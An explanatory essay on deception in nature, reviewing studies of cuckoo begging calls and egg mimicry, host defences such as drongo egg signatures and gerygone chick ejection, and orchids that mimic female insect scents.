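In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested whether the common cuckoo's bright mouth, which had seemed the obvious example of a supernormal stimulus, makes hosts bring more food. They artificially reddened the gapes of the hosts' own nestlings, which left the chicks' size and species unchanged. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave the red-mouthed chicks no more food than their nestmates, and changing the gape colour of whole reed warbler broods did not affect feeding either.

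This is good evidence against a general preference for redder mouths, but only if the colour the researchers produced looks redder to a bird. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) objected in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* that earlier experiments had ignored how birds see. Birds detect ultraviolet light, so two mouths that look the same to a human may look different to a parent bird.

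Researchers calculated how strongly the colours of hawk-cuckoo and bluetail chicks would stimulate a bird's light receptors, and how easily a bird could tell the two species' colours apart. The hawk-cuckoo's signals, especially the wing patch, were more visible than the host chick's, and differed in hue mainly because they reflected more ultraviolet.

The result means the supernormal explanation is still possible for the hawk-cuckoo, but it doesn't overturn the earlier experiments, which used a different parasite and host. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had yet tested how parents respond to the exaggerated colour. Parents don't necessarily accept something because it is easy to see. A bright red egg is conspicuous to a herring gull, but Tinbergen's gulls threw red objects out of the nest.

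*Signal exploitation by parasitic young in birds* (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of exploitation that are often confused in the argument over "supernormal" stimuli. In *signal exploitation*, the parasite uses a signal that host chicks and parents already use with each other. In *sensory exploitation*, it uses something else to which the parents happen to be sensitive. The cuckoo's rapid calls are signal exploitation, since call rate already affects how much warblers feed their own young. Exploiting a special attraction to red would probably be sensory exploitation, but the experiments so far have not found such an attraction.

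### Barn swallows that fed less

All these hosts had a long history with cuckoos. If the begging call appeals to birds in general, it should also work on species that cuckoos seldom parasitise. Tian, Han and colleagues tested this on barn swallows in a nature reserve in north-eastern China, expecting the calls to increase feeding (*Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings*, 2025).

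The local cuckoos' main host is the Oriental reed warbler, and they had laid eggs in 62 of 373 warbler nests. An earlier survey of 349 barn swallow nests had found no cuckoo eggs, but from 2021 the team found one parasitised swallow nest each year in a nearby village. Cuckoo chicks can survive in swallow nests until they fledge.

The team fixed a small speaker within 30 cm of each nest and filmed the parents' visits for an hour per treatment, when the swallow chicks were about 12 or 13 days old. Every nest had an hour of silence first, with the speaker in place. The team then played recordings of swallow chicks, cuckoos from Oriental reed warbler nests and, in 2023 only, a cuckoo from a barn swallow nest, in random order. The experiment covered 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and up to 48 in 2023.

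In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the recording had no effect.

| Recording | Chicks recorded | Loudness at 2.5 m | Males, against silence | Females, against silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barn swallow chicks | From 10 nests | 65.8 dB | Different (p = 0.010) | No significant difference |
| Cuckoos from Oriental reed warbler nests | From 10 nests | 62.3 dB | Fed less (p < 0.001) | Fed less (p = 0.037) |
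| Cuckoo from a barn swallow nest | 1 | 59.5 dB | Fed less (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |

Males also fed less during either cuckoo recording than during the swallow recording. Females did so only for the cuckoos from reed warbler nests.

The cuckoo recordings were quieter than the swallow recording. The call of the cuckoo from the swallow nest was 6.3 dB quieter, or about half the sound pressure. The lower volume may explain why the cuckoo calls didn't increase feeding, but it is harder to see how it would reduce feeding below the level during silence.

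The swallow recording is a more serious problem. If the method worked as it had with reed warblers, the calls of extra swallow chicks should have made the parents feed more, but neither sex clearly did. For males, the difference between the swallow recording and silence was significant over all three years together, but not in 2023 alone or in the two earlier years alone, and the other comparisons suggest that the recording lowered feeding. A speaker playing close to the nest may have disturbed the parents. They may also have been near the limit of what they could catch, since chicks of that age grow fast, but that would explain only why feeding didn't rise, not why it might have fallen.

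Silence always came first, so anything that changed over the day could have affected the comparison with silence, although the statistical models accounted for playback order and time of day. The comparison between cuckoo and swallow calls is more reliable because both were played through a speaker in random order. Both parents responded less to the cuckoo calls from reed warbler nests than to the swallow calls.

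The recording from the swallow nest deserves little weight on its own. The researchers had to record it on a mobile phone, and the chick was about 20 days old, whereas the other cuckoos were 12 days old. Because the recording came from only one chick, the result might reflect something peculiar to that individual. Tian and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

They suggest that males may respond more sharply because the song-related areas of their brains are larger, or that females keep up their visits to compensate when males make fewer, but the experiment didn't test either idea. They also played the cuckoo calls over a nest full of swallow chicks, so the experiment doesn't show how swallows would treat an actual cuckoo, whose single large gape the parents would also see.

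### Which calls carry over to other hosts

A call tuned to one host's rule can therefore fail with another host, and may even deter it. Other parasites' calls have worked on more than one host. Gloag and Kacelnik (2013), in *Host manipulation via begging call structure in the brood-parasitic shiny cowbird*, studied a cowbird that lays in the nests of many species. Its chicks give a trembling call, and house wrens fed their broods more when this call was played than when wren calls were played at the same rate and volume. Each syllable had about the same effect as one whole wren call, so a single cowbird call works like several wren calls in quick succession. Great tits, which have no history of parasitism, responded in much the same way.

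Tian and colleagues also cite a playback experiment by Li and Hauber in which common cuckoo calls made red-winged blackbirds, an American species outside the cuckoo's usual range, bring more food than cowbird calls did. If many birds work harder when they hear more calls, the cuckoo's trick should work on many species, so the barn swallow result is surprising. Swallows may respond to some other quality of the call, but no experiment has identified one.

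Even a host that a parasite uses constantly may respond only partly to the parasite's chick. Rivers, Blundell and Rothstein (2014), in *Mismatched begging displays between foreign and host offspring reduce brood parasite fitness*, studied Bell's vireos in Kansas, where brown-headed cowbirds had laid in more than 70% of 689 vireo nests. They left either a single cowbird chick or a single red-winged blackbird chick in each test nest and filmed the parents. The red-winged blackbird is related to the cowbird but isn't a parasite.

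The blackbirds begged at least as intensely as the cowbirds, and the vireos fed the two about equally. But they brought either chick significantly less food than they brought a brood of four vireos, and the foreign chicks were in poorer condition as a result. The cowbird uses one general begging display for all its hosts, and with vireos that display gets it enough food to survive but not a full ration.

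Common cuckoos are divided into races that each favour one host. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared the calls of chicks from four of these races with those of their hosts' chicks. Cuckoo chicks of every race made the same notes, whatever the host's chicks sounded like, but the races called at different rates. Changing the call rate alone may therefore be enough to suit several hosts, provided they all respond to it.

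Levaillant's cuckoo, a related African species, matches more of the host's call but matches fewer hosts. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* reports that the calls young cuckoos gave between feeds closely resembled those of their main West African host's young, while cuckoos with secondary hosts showed little or no such resemblance.

Some chicks can adjust their calls after hatching. *Socially Acquired Host-Specific Mimicry and the Evolution of Host Races in Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoo* (2008) reports an experiment in which researchers moved the eggs of this Australian cuckoo into the nests of a secondary host. The chicks began with the call of the primary host's young. Over a few days, the foster parents' responses shaped their calls, which became more variable and then came to resemble those of the new host's young.

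Tian and colleagues note that common cuckoos may do something similar. In their data, female swallows cut their feeding for cuckoos that had grown up with reed warblers, but not significantly for the one that had grown up with swallows. This difference is consistent with learning, but it could also be chance, because the swallow-raised sample was a single chick on a quiet phone recording. The males also cut their feeding for both kinds of cuckoo.

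## Cuckoo eggs and the hosts that reject them

A cuckoo chick can beg from its foster parents only if they first accepted its egg, and many hosts are harder to fool with an egg than with a chick. Because hosts throw out odd-looking eggs, selection has favoured cuckoo eggs that resemble the host's. Both sides of this arms race are fairly easy to measure, because researchers can photograph the eggs and record whether the host keeps them.

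As a defence, each female in some host species lays eggs with a colour and pattern of her own, called a *signature*, and can throw out any egg that doesn't match. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* traces the idea back more than a century to Charles Swynnerton, who studied egg rejection in south-eastern Africa. A good signature is unlike other females', so a parasite can match only a few females' eggs. It also varies little within one clutch, because a female whose own eggs vary has to tolerate rough copies.

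With signatures, the evaluator differs slightly between nests because the score v is an egg's similarity to one particular female's clutch. An egg accepted in one nest may therefore be rejected in another.

### Near-perfect forgeries in drongo nests

The African cuckoo lays almost exclusively in the nests of the fork-tailed drongo, an aggressive songbird of sub-Saharan Africa. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched, but each female lays one kind all her life. Cuckoo eggs cover the same range. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, tested whether each female's consistent egg type, or "signature", still protects drongos when cuckoo eggs mimic theirs so closely.

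The researchers first measured cuckoo and drongo eggs from a site in southern Zambia. In a model of bird vision, the background colours of the average cuckoo egg and the average drongo egg differed by 0.12 units in hue and 0.56 in brightness, while a bird needs a difference of about 1 to tell two colours apart. Markings covered more of the cuckoo eggs, but no other measure of pattern differed clearly. A statistical classifier that used colour and pattern correctly identified 65.0% of cuckoo eggs and 67.1% of drongo eggs, when guessing would get half of them right. The researchers sometimes didn't notice a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

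Next they tested the drongos. At 114 nests, they replaced one of the female's eggs with another drongo's egg, as a stand-in for a cuckoo egg, and checked the nest for four days. The drongos rejected 76 of these eggs and accepted 38. This two-thirds rate isn't an estimate of how often drongos reject cuckoo eggs, because the team chose similar-looking eggs where it could. With random eggs, the drongos would have accepted too few to show how different an egg had to look before they rejected it.

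No single feature explained the drongos' choices well. The best predictor was the total difference between the two eggs across five measures of pattern, and adding colour didn't improve the prediction. This makes sense if the cuckoo's eggs match the drongos' on average, since no one feature then reliably distinguishes them. A drongo may detect the cuckoo's egg by the number of markings in one nest and by their contrast in another.

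Lund and colleagues then paired a real cuckoo egg with a real drongo egg at random 1,000 times, and used the rule from the field trials to predict how often drongos would reject the cuckoo egg. The predicted rate was 93.7%. They calculated that it would fall to 35.9% if every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, so most of the protection comes from the variety among drongos' eggs.

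The 93.7% rejection rate comes from a simulation, and nobody has observed drongos rejecting that share of real cuckoo eggs. The simulation used only 28 cuckoo eggs, and the rule explained about 30% of the variation in the trials. Lund and colleagues advise caution about the exact number but trust the comparison with the uniform population.

The nest counts are another reason for caution. The team found cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of 196 drongo nests. If drongos had accepted all of those eggs, and they accept only 6.3% of cuckoo eggs, cuckoos must have laid about 0.173 ÷ 0.063 = 2.7 eggs per drongo nest, which seems far too many. Either the drongos had yet to reject most of the eggs the team found, or the true rejection rate is lower.

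### Sixteen kinds of egg

Drongos would accept one cuckoo egg in 16, or 6.25%, if their egg signatures came in 16 equally common types, each drongo accepted only its own type, and cuckoos laid in nests at random. The simulation predicts a similar rate of 6.3%.

The cuckoos could not improve on this by changing which eggs they lay. If a share pᵢ of drongos and a share qᵢ of cuckoos lay type i, the chance of a match is

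p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p₁₆q₁₆.

When every pᵢ is 1/16, the sum is 1/16 whatever types the cuckoos lay. But if a quarter of the drongos laid the same type, cuckoos specialising in it would match 25% of the time. Drongos with rarer eggs would then raise more young, and the common type would become less common. Parasitism should therefore push the signatures towards an even spread.

Real signatures don't fall into neat types, so 16 is only a measure of how varied they are. It is probably also too high, because the simple calculation assumes that a drongo always accepts a matching egg. In the simulated uniform population, drongos accepted only 64.1% of cuckoo eggs. At that rate, ten types would be enough, because 0.641 ÷ 10 is about 0.064.

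A host can produce such variety with only a few features. Four features with two forms each give 16 combinations if they vary independently, but fewer if, for example, every reddish egg is also speckled. Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, examined nine aspects of egg colour, brightness and pattern in different species. They used entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals 4 bits for 16 equally common types, and concluded that the hosts of parasites had evolved signatures that carry more information.

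### Cuckoos that might choose the nest

All this assumes that cuckoos lay at random. Hosts that differ in which eggs they accept are well protected against an egg that is a good match on average, but much less so if the cuckoo can choose the nest. Suppose a cuckoo knows what its own egg looks like and can inspect k nests before laying. With 16 types, the chance that at least one nest matches is 1 − (15/16)ᵏ. That is 28% for five nests and 48% for ten, even though the egg is no better a mimic.

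Antonov, Stokke and colleagues (2012) point out in *Are Cuckoos Maximizing Egg Mimicry by Selecting Host Individuals* that as host eggs become more varied, selection should favour cuckoos that choose nests with eggs like their own. But a cuckoo would need to know what its own egg looks like and find enough nests at the right stage. Lund says in the University of Cambridge's *Cracking the great cuckoo cover-up* (2023) that individual African cuckoos don't target drongo nests with eggs that match their own.

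Common cuckoos may choose nests whose eggs match their own when they parasitise the Daurian redstart, which lays blue eggs in some nests and pink eggs in others. Zhang, Santema and colleagues (2023) placed dummy clutches of each colour beside active redstart nests and concluded that cuckoos preferred nests with blue eggs (*Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy*).

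Wang and Liang (2023), in *Random egg laying in host nests, rather than egg-matching*, doubt that cuckoos choose nests with eggs that match their own. Cuckoos usually lay in the afternoon or at dusk, and Zhang and colleagues checked nests from five in the afternoon and again the next morning. A redstart with pink eggs could have thrown out a cuckoo egg before the next check, which would make random laying look like a preference for blue eggs. Continuous filming would show whether this happened. Zhang and colleagues replied that the advantages and disadvantages of being choosy may differ between hosts, so cuckoos may match eggs in some places and not in others.

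### Two chicks in a lifetime

If African cuckoos don't choose nests, it is hard to see from Lund's figures how they survive. A female laying 20 eggs a year would have 20 × 0.063 = 1.26 accepted. Only 20.2% of drongo nests survive predators and other losses, which leaves about 0.25 fledglings a year, or roughly two in a life of eight or nine years. These would replace their parents only if both lived to breed. A common cuckoo laying as many eggs would produce an average of 5.4 fledglings a year.

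The researchers doubt that a population could last at that rate, yet the African cuckoo is common across much of the continent. They suggest that this part of Zambia is a hotspot where drongos defend themselves unusually well, and that cuckoos arriving from elsewhere make up for the losses. African cuckoos may also live long enough to replace themselves even though few of their eggs succeed. If the true rejection rate were 85% rather than 93.7%, more than twice as many cuckoos would fledge.

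### Why many hosts accept the egg

Drongos are unusual in defending themselves this well. In field tests collected in *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour*, four Australian hosts removed only 0% to 12.5% of model eggs that didn't resemble their own.

One explanation is evolutionary lag, in which a useful defence hasn't had time to evolve or spread. Lund and colleagues note that the common cuckoo's hosts tend to lay less varied eggs than drongos do and to reject foreign eggs less often. They suggest that ice ages interrupted the evolutionary contests between the common cuckoo and its hosts, while Africa's more stable climate allowed drongos and cuckoos to continue theirs for longer.

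Another explanation is that hosts do better by accepting some cuckoo eggs, because strict hosts make mistakes. In six of the 114 drongo trials, the birds threw out an egg of their own, and in four of those they kept the foreign egg. As with oystercatchers and giant eggs, strictness is worthwhile only if the bird meets the false signal often enough. About 5% of reed warbler nests at Wicken Fen, in eastern England, contain a cuckoo egg. Suppose a clutch has four eggs, the cuckoo removes one when it lays, and rejecting the cuckoo egg saves the other three. A warbler that always rejected the cuckoo egg would save an average of 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 eggs per nest. If its strictness also made it lose one of its own eggs in more than about 16% of the other nests, it would do better to accept every egg. If only 1% of nests contained a cuckoo egg, that limit would fall to about 3%.

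If host defences reflect a balance, hosts should be stricter where cuckoos are present, and reed warblers do adjust their defences to the local risk. But evolutionary lag probably matters too. It can delay a defence from evolving, and it can also preserve one after the threat has gone. Cuckoos now parasitise fewer than 1% of red-backed shrike nests in most places, probably because shrikes became good at rejecting eggs, and such defences can persist for many years after the parasite has gone. Balance may explain the behaviour of some hosts and lag that of others.

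A host may also fail to remove a cuckoo's egg because the egg is too large to grip. The fan-tailed gerygone, a tiny songbird of New Caledonia, accepts the shining bronze-cuckoo's egg, which is about 20% larger than its own and a different colour. Attisano (2026), a zoologist summarising his own experiments for a degree application, reports that gerygones threw out undersized artificial eggs of any colour, but never ones as large as real eggs. He concludes that the birds recognise the cuckoo's egg but can't grip it. They could also just be clearing small objects out of the nest, since they threw out undersized eggs even when these were the colour of their own.

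### Throwing out the chick

Birds that reject a fairly good copy of their egg will often feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own young. Arnon Lotem proposed an explanation based on how hosts learn. A bird that learns what its eggs look like from its first clutch will see its own eggs, even if one in the nest is a cuckoo's. But if it learned what its chicks look like from its first brood, it might see only a cuckoo chick that had emptied the nest, and would then reject its own young in every later year.

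Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, argues that this model doesn't fit most known cases, partly because first-time breeders often reject foreign eggs and so can't have learned to do so entirely from experience. He favours a simpler explanation. A host that rejects most cuckoo eggs rarely meets a cuckoo chick, so there is little selection for recognising one. Chick rejection should therefore appear mainly in hosts that accept the eggs.

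Gerygones fit that prediction. Grim describes two studies that filmed Australian gerygones picking up live bronze-cuckoo chicks in their bills and dropping them out of the nest. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* (Attisano, Sato and colleagues, 2018) reports cuckoo eggs in 30 of 190 fan-tailed gerygone nests in New Caledonia. The parents never ejected a cuckoo egg or one of their own chicks, but they removed the cuckoo chicks, usually within a day of hatching. Removing them that early saves the brood, which the cuckoo would otherwise push out.

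It isn't obvious how they tell the chicks apart. Gerygone chicks can have pale or dark skin, and some broods contain both. Using photographs and a model of bird vision, Attisano and colleagues found that pale and dark gerygone chicks differed from each other more than the cuckoo chick differed from the kind it mimics. Parents that judged by looks alone would therefore risk ejecting some of their own young. However, the colour comparison included only three cuckoo chicks.

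Attisano's later experiments point to other cues. Gerygones more often ejected foster chicks that had lost their natal down or that appeared before the nest's own eggs hatched. The colour of artificial chicks made no difference. Calls may also be a cue in Australia. In *Imperfect mimicry of host begging calls by a brood parasitic cuckoo*, Noh, Gloag and colleagues (2021) found that little bronze-cuckoo chicks sound most like their gerygone hosts' chicks just after hatching, when the hosts usually reject them, and less so as they grow.

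### A hawk's call beside the nest

A female common cuckoo lays quickly and in secret, but often gives a loud, rapid chuckle just afterwards. The chuckle resembles the call of a sparrowhawk, which kills small birds but doesn't threaten their eggs. In *Female cuckoo calls misdirect host defences towards the wrong enemy*, York and Davies tested whether the call draws the hosts' attention away from the eggs.

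Researchers painted one egg brown in each of 72 reed warbler clutches, put a wooden cuckoo on the nest and played one of four calls when a parent returned. Predators took two of the clutches before the researchers checked them a day later.

| Call | Nests that kept the brown egg | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Collared dove (harmless) | 6 of 18 | 33% |
| Male cuckoo | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| Female cuckoo | 13 of 17 | 76% |
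| Sparrowhawk | 13 of 18 | 72% |

After three days, warblers that had heard the female cuckoo were still more than twice as likely to have kept the egg as those that had heard the male, although the difference across all four calls was no longer statistically clear. The calls didn't change how fiercely the warblers mobbed the wooden cuckoo. In separate tests, both the female cuckoo's call and the hawk's made incubating warblers look around for danger. Tits at feeders reacted the same way, although cuckoos hardly ever use them as hosts.

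The call avoids the problem that egg signatures pose for cuckoos. Every drongo judges eggs by a different standard, but all small birds fear the same hawks, so a single call could work at any nest. Hosts also can't easily become fussier about the call, because a warbler that ignores a real hawk may die, whereas one fooled by a cuckoo may lose a brood.

Researchers disagree about whether the birds mistake the caller for a hawk. In *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) played calls at 45 nests of Oriental reed warblers in two Chinese wetlands. Female cuckoo calls drove birds off the nest in both wetlands, but sparrowhawk calls did so in only one. Wang and colleagues think the cuckoo call's rapid rhythm alarms the birds, and mention unpublished trials in which a slowed cuckoo call had no effect. They used a slower sparrowhawk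 call than York and Davies, which may partly explain the difference in results.

Red-backed shrikes can tell a cuckoo's call from a sparrowhawk's, so the calls are evidently different enough for a host to learn or evolve to distinguish them. Sulej, Charalambidou and Golawski (2025), in *Red-backed Shrikes (Lanius collurio) resist acoustic mimicry by the Common Cuckoo*, played calls near 62 nests in Poland. The shrikes tended to hide when they heard the sparrowhawk but to approach the speaker when they heard the cuckoo. On migration in Cyprus, when they had no nests to defend, 92% reacted to the sparrowhawk's call and 26% to the cuckoo's, which was not significantly more than the 11% that reacted to a dove's.

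Mimicking a hawk also fails if the host isn't afraid of hawks. Attwood, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry*, put painted models near drongo nests, and the drongos dived at the hawk about as readily as at the cuckoo. In a later trial, drongos knocked a model hawk's head off within two minutes. Drongos are dangerous to approach, but about 20% of their nests survived, compared with 10% for bulbuls and 14% for bush-shrikes in the same area. The few cuckoo eggs that drongos accept therefore have a better chance than they would with a gentler host.

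## Orchids that imitate female wasps and bees

Several hundred species of orchid deceive male insects by giving off a scent like the one a female wasp or bee uses to attract males. A male tries to mate with the flower and carries away its pollen, but gets no nectar or other reward. Biologists call this *sexual deception*, and *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* reports it in at least 22 orchid genera.

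### From scent to pollen

These orchids attract males mainly by scent. Phillips, van Kints and colleagues (2025), in *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?*, credit the naturalist Edith Coleman with showing, almost a century ago, that wasps could find orchids hidden from sight. In later experiments, males still flew to flowers inside mesh or velvet that let the smell through. Vereecken and colleagues (2011), who describe these experiments, also report that male bees regularly try to mate with small plastic beads carrying a synthetic copy of the scent.

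Rakosy, Streinzer and colleagues (2012) report in *Floral visual signal increases reproductive success in a sexually deceptive orchid* that sight helps once the male is close. He lands on the flower's lip, an enlarged middle petal that may resemble a female insect in shape and texture, and tries to mate with it. *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid* describes how this leads to pollination in *Ophrys*, a Mediterranean genus of more than 250 species. Bundles of pollen called *pollinia* stick to the male's body as he tries to mate. If another flower of the same species fools him, the pollinia can touch its stigma, the surface that receives pollen.

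The flower's shape also has to put the male in the right position. In *Cryptostylis ovata*, an orchid of south-western Australia, the pollen sits on the underside of the flower. The wasp has to crawl underneath and back in until the tip of his abdomen touches the pollen.

Many males drop out before this point. Phillips and colleagues cite an earlier field study in which 33% of the wasps that landed on a *C. ovata* flower tried to mate with it. About three-quarters of the visitors then left the patch. Among those that stayed, 22% tried to mate with the second flower and 11% with the third. As with Tinbergen's bee-hunting wasps, it is hard to get a male through the whole sequence. But an orchid can tolerate many failed attempts, because each does it very little harm and other males will come.

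### One compound, or two

*Chiloglottis*, a genus of small Australian orchids, needs very little chemistry to attract its pollinators. Wong, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for the Involvement of Fatty Acid Biosynthesis and Degradation*, describe how three species use compounds called *chiloglottones*, which mimic the sex pheromones of female wasps:

| Orchid | Compounds in the lure | Measured amount per flower |
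|---|---|---|
| *C. trapeziformis* | Chiloglottone 1 | About 1,600 nanograms |
| *C. valida* | Chiloglottone 1 | About 1,000 nanograms |
| A near-lookalike of *C. valida* | Chiloglottones 1 and 2 | About 70 and 1,000 nanograms |

The first two orchids attract different species of wasp with the same molecule. They can share this signal without mixing their pollen partly because they mostly grow in different places.

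A nanogram is a billionth of a gram, so the largest of these doses is less than two millionths of a gram. The orchid has to get only one or two quantities right, while an image attack adjusts thousands of pixel values. One or two are enough because the male's response depends heavily on those particular compounds. The hard part of the search is finding the right molecule among all those that a flower might release.

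Natural selection could only act on molecules that a plant was able to make, and chiloglottones are close to ordinary plant chemistry. Plants build and break down fatty acids, and the orchids probably make chiloglottones by joining two short fragments from those processes. Wong and colleagues found the relevant genes more active in the callus, the insect-like bump on the lip that emits the scent, than in the rest of the lip. When they treated flowers with cerulenin, a drug that blocks an enzyme used in building fatty acids, chiloglottone production fell by 64% to 88%, depending on the species and compound. The experiment doesn't show whether the fragments come from building fatty acids or from breaking them down, because blocking the first process may also reduce the supply of fatty acids for the second. Either way, the orchid seems to have redirected existing chemical processes in a small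 part of the flower.

### Plant waxes and the air

*Ophrys* orchids attract bees largely with *alkenes*, oily hydrocarbons also found on the surfaces of many plants and insects. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, looked for alkenes in 20 related species, most of them from other genera. They found at least traces in 18, and concluded that the ancestors of *Ophrys* made alkenes before any of them deceived a bee. Selection therefore started with a weak version of the signal.

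Phillips and colleagues looked for the compounds that make male wasps try to mate with *Cryptostylis* flowers. All five Australian species depend on one wasp, *Lissopimpla excelsa*, for pollination. Earlier work had found an acid in *C. ovata* that draws the males close but doesn't make them try to mate. The team cut flowers into four parts and offered each part to wild wasps. The centre and tip of the lip drew about twice as many responses as the other parts and contained two alkenes, one of which was also abundant in female wasps.

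The researchers then put synthetic compounds on red 3D-printed plastic flowers and showed them to wasps for three minutes at a time. They counted landings, some of which led to attempted mating, separately from approaches in which the wasp did not land.

| Scent on the plastic flower | Trials | Approaches only | Landings | Landings with attempted mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid | 12 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
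| Alkenes | 12 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Acid and alkenes | 19 | 23 | 14 | 2 |
| Aldehydes | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Acid and aldehydes | 12 | 19 | 27 | 8 |

The alkenes worked only in very large amounts, about 4.5 milligrams per dummy, so Phillips and colleagues suspected that they turned into something more potent. In air, alkenes of this kind can break into smaller molecules called *aldehydes*, which evaporate more easily. About 0.003 milligrams of the expected aldehydes with the acid drew roughly three times as many landings per trial as the alkenes with the acid. Neither the acid nor the aldehydes did much alone, so the male apparently needs the acid to attract him and the aldehydes to make him land and try to mate.

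The wasps attempted few matings, and their responses varied so much from day to day that only trials run over the same days are properly comparable. The aldehyde and alkene trials were run over the same days.

The team proposes that the orchid mimics a *pro-pheromone*, a substance that turns into a pheromone after its release. The flower would only have to coat its lip with the alkenes, and the air would then convert them to aldehydes. This would be the first known case in a plant, although researchers recently found that the surface waxes of poplar and corn also break down into active aldehydes. Phillips and colleagues haven't shown that the reaction happens on the orchid. They found small amounts of one expected aldehyde in the flowers, traces of a second and none of the third, and the plant might make them itself. Treating flowers with antioxidants, which should slow the reaction, would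 help test whether it occurs there. The alkenes are of an unusual type, so an ordinary leaf wax probably wouldn't have the same effect.

Crossing two orchid species can produce a larger change in scent than gradual evolution within one species. *Hybrid floral scent novelty drives pollinator shift in sexually deceptive orchids* compares how the scents of orchids in a hybrid zone attract three bee species, and attributes a change of pollinator to the hybrids' new scent. Interbreeding could therefore let an orchid attract a new pollinator without first evolving through scents that attract none.

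### A scent that males prefer to local females

The orchid *Ophrys exaltata* attracts males of *Colletes cunicularius*, a solitary bee, with the same main scent compounds as the female bee but in slightly different proportions. Vereecken and Schiestl (2008), in *The evolution of imperfect floral mimicry*, asked whether this difference was a fault in the copy. Science News' *Better than a local lady* (2008) reports that they studied 15 populations of the orchid and the bee. Males always preferred the scent of females from elsewhere to that of local females, and always preferred the orchid's scent to that of any female. When the researchers changed the proportions of three compounds in the female's scent to match the orchid's, males found the altered scent as attractive as the orchid's.

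Vereecken and Schiestl attribute the result to a preference for unfamiliar females. This preference could help males avoid mating with close relatives, and an orchid that smells like a female from another place would benefit from it. The orchid's blend may instead be a supernormal signal, with more of some quality that the males' sense of smell happens to favour, as a gull chick may favour a striped rod.

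Testing blends with more and less of a compound than local females produce would distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the compound makes up 50% of the local females' blend, 45% or 55% in females from elsewhere, and 60% in the orchid. If males like unfamiliar scents, a 40% blend, which no females produce, should attract them about as well as the orchid's. If they like more of the compound, the 40% blend should be the least attractive of these.

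The results with real females suggest that males prefer unfamiliar scents. If males in every population preferred more of one compound, those living among females rich in it should prefer local females, but males always preferred females from elsewhere. Unfamiliarity is a harder explanation for why males preferred the orchid even to these foreign females. The orchid would have to smell less familiar than they do, although it grows where the males live and they may meet it often. If the preference depended on what a male had already smelled, it should weaken where males often meet the orchid. The orchid may therefore attract males through both its unfamiliar scent and something else in its blend.

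Both explanations fit the way selection acts on the orchid. A plant leaves more seed if its scent makes males visit, whether or not the scent resembles a real female's. Researchers who measure only that resemblance can easily mistake an effective but inexact scent for poor mimicry. A chemist had earlier made a version of this mistake by proposing that *Ophrys* flowers produce only second-rate attractants. *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination* reports that tests on another species, *O. sphegodes*, and its bee disproved this.

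### What the wasps lose

Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein (2008) found in *Orchid sexual deceit provokes ejaculation* that male pollinators of *Cryptostylis* orchids frequently ejaculate on the flowers. This contradicts researchers' long-held assumption that a male insect loses little by courting a flower. Phillips and colleagues know of only one other confirmed case of pollinators ejaculating on a flower, in a South African orchid that deceives a beetle.

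Brunton Martin, O'Hanlon and Gaskett (2020), in *Orchid sexual deceit affects pollinator sperm transfer*, measured how much sperm male *Lissopimpla* wasps lose to orchids. A male carried about 50,000 sperm on average and released about a tenth of them in one encounter. If he lost a tenth of what remained at each flower and made no more, he would have about 30,000 left after five flowers. Males that had mated with an orchid had significantly less sperm than males that hadn't, but the researchers think the shortage may be temporary.

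Males from places where the orchids grow also released less sperm on a flower than males from places without them. Wasps that live among the orchids may have evolved to release less, or individual males may have learned something about orchids. Males may also release less sperm per mating whenever females seem plentiful, and a place full of orchids would smell as if it had many females. The comparison between sites can't distinguish these explanations.

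The orchids also harm female wasps by competing with them for males' attention. Wong and Schiestl (2002), in *How an orchid harms its pollinator*, placed females of *Neozeleboria cryptoides* near *Chiloglottis trapeziformis*. These females attracted fewer males than females without orchids nearby did, and none of the males tried to mate with them. A large patch of orchids reduced the number of males more than a small one did. Females in this wasp family have no wings, so they are probably slow to move away from the flowers.

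Much of this harm comes from the males' defence. Wong and Schiestl found that males couldn't distinguish the chemical cues of orchids from those of female wasps, but learned to avoid areas with orchids. They then also avoid females calling from those areas.

### Avoidance that fades within a day

In *Short-term but not long-term patch avoidance in an orchid-pollinating solitary wasp*, Whitehead and Peakall tested how long an individual wasp avoids a place where it was deceived. They put out baits with synthetic pheromone for 4 or 60 minutes, and visits fell rapidly after the first minute and stayed low. They also marked wasps with tiny labels and tried to catch them again. A male caught at a bait was more likely to turn up at the same place after 24 hours. If males remember where they were deceived, the memory doesn't seem to last longer than a day.

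This short memory may help the orchid. *C. trapeziformis* spreads by cloning itself and can fertilise itself, so the flowers in a patch may be genetically identical. A male that leaves after being deceived once carries the pollen away from the patch. The wasps in the study typically moved about 15 metres, and at most 161 metres, far enough to reach a different plant.

Some orchids also vary in appearance from flower to flower, so a male that has learned to ignore one flower may still court the next. *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation* presents evidence that males learn the markings of individual *Ophrys heldreichii* flowers. This variation helps the orchids deceive males, whereas variation among drongo eggs protects the host from cuckoos.

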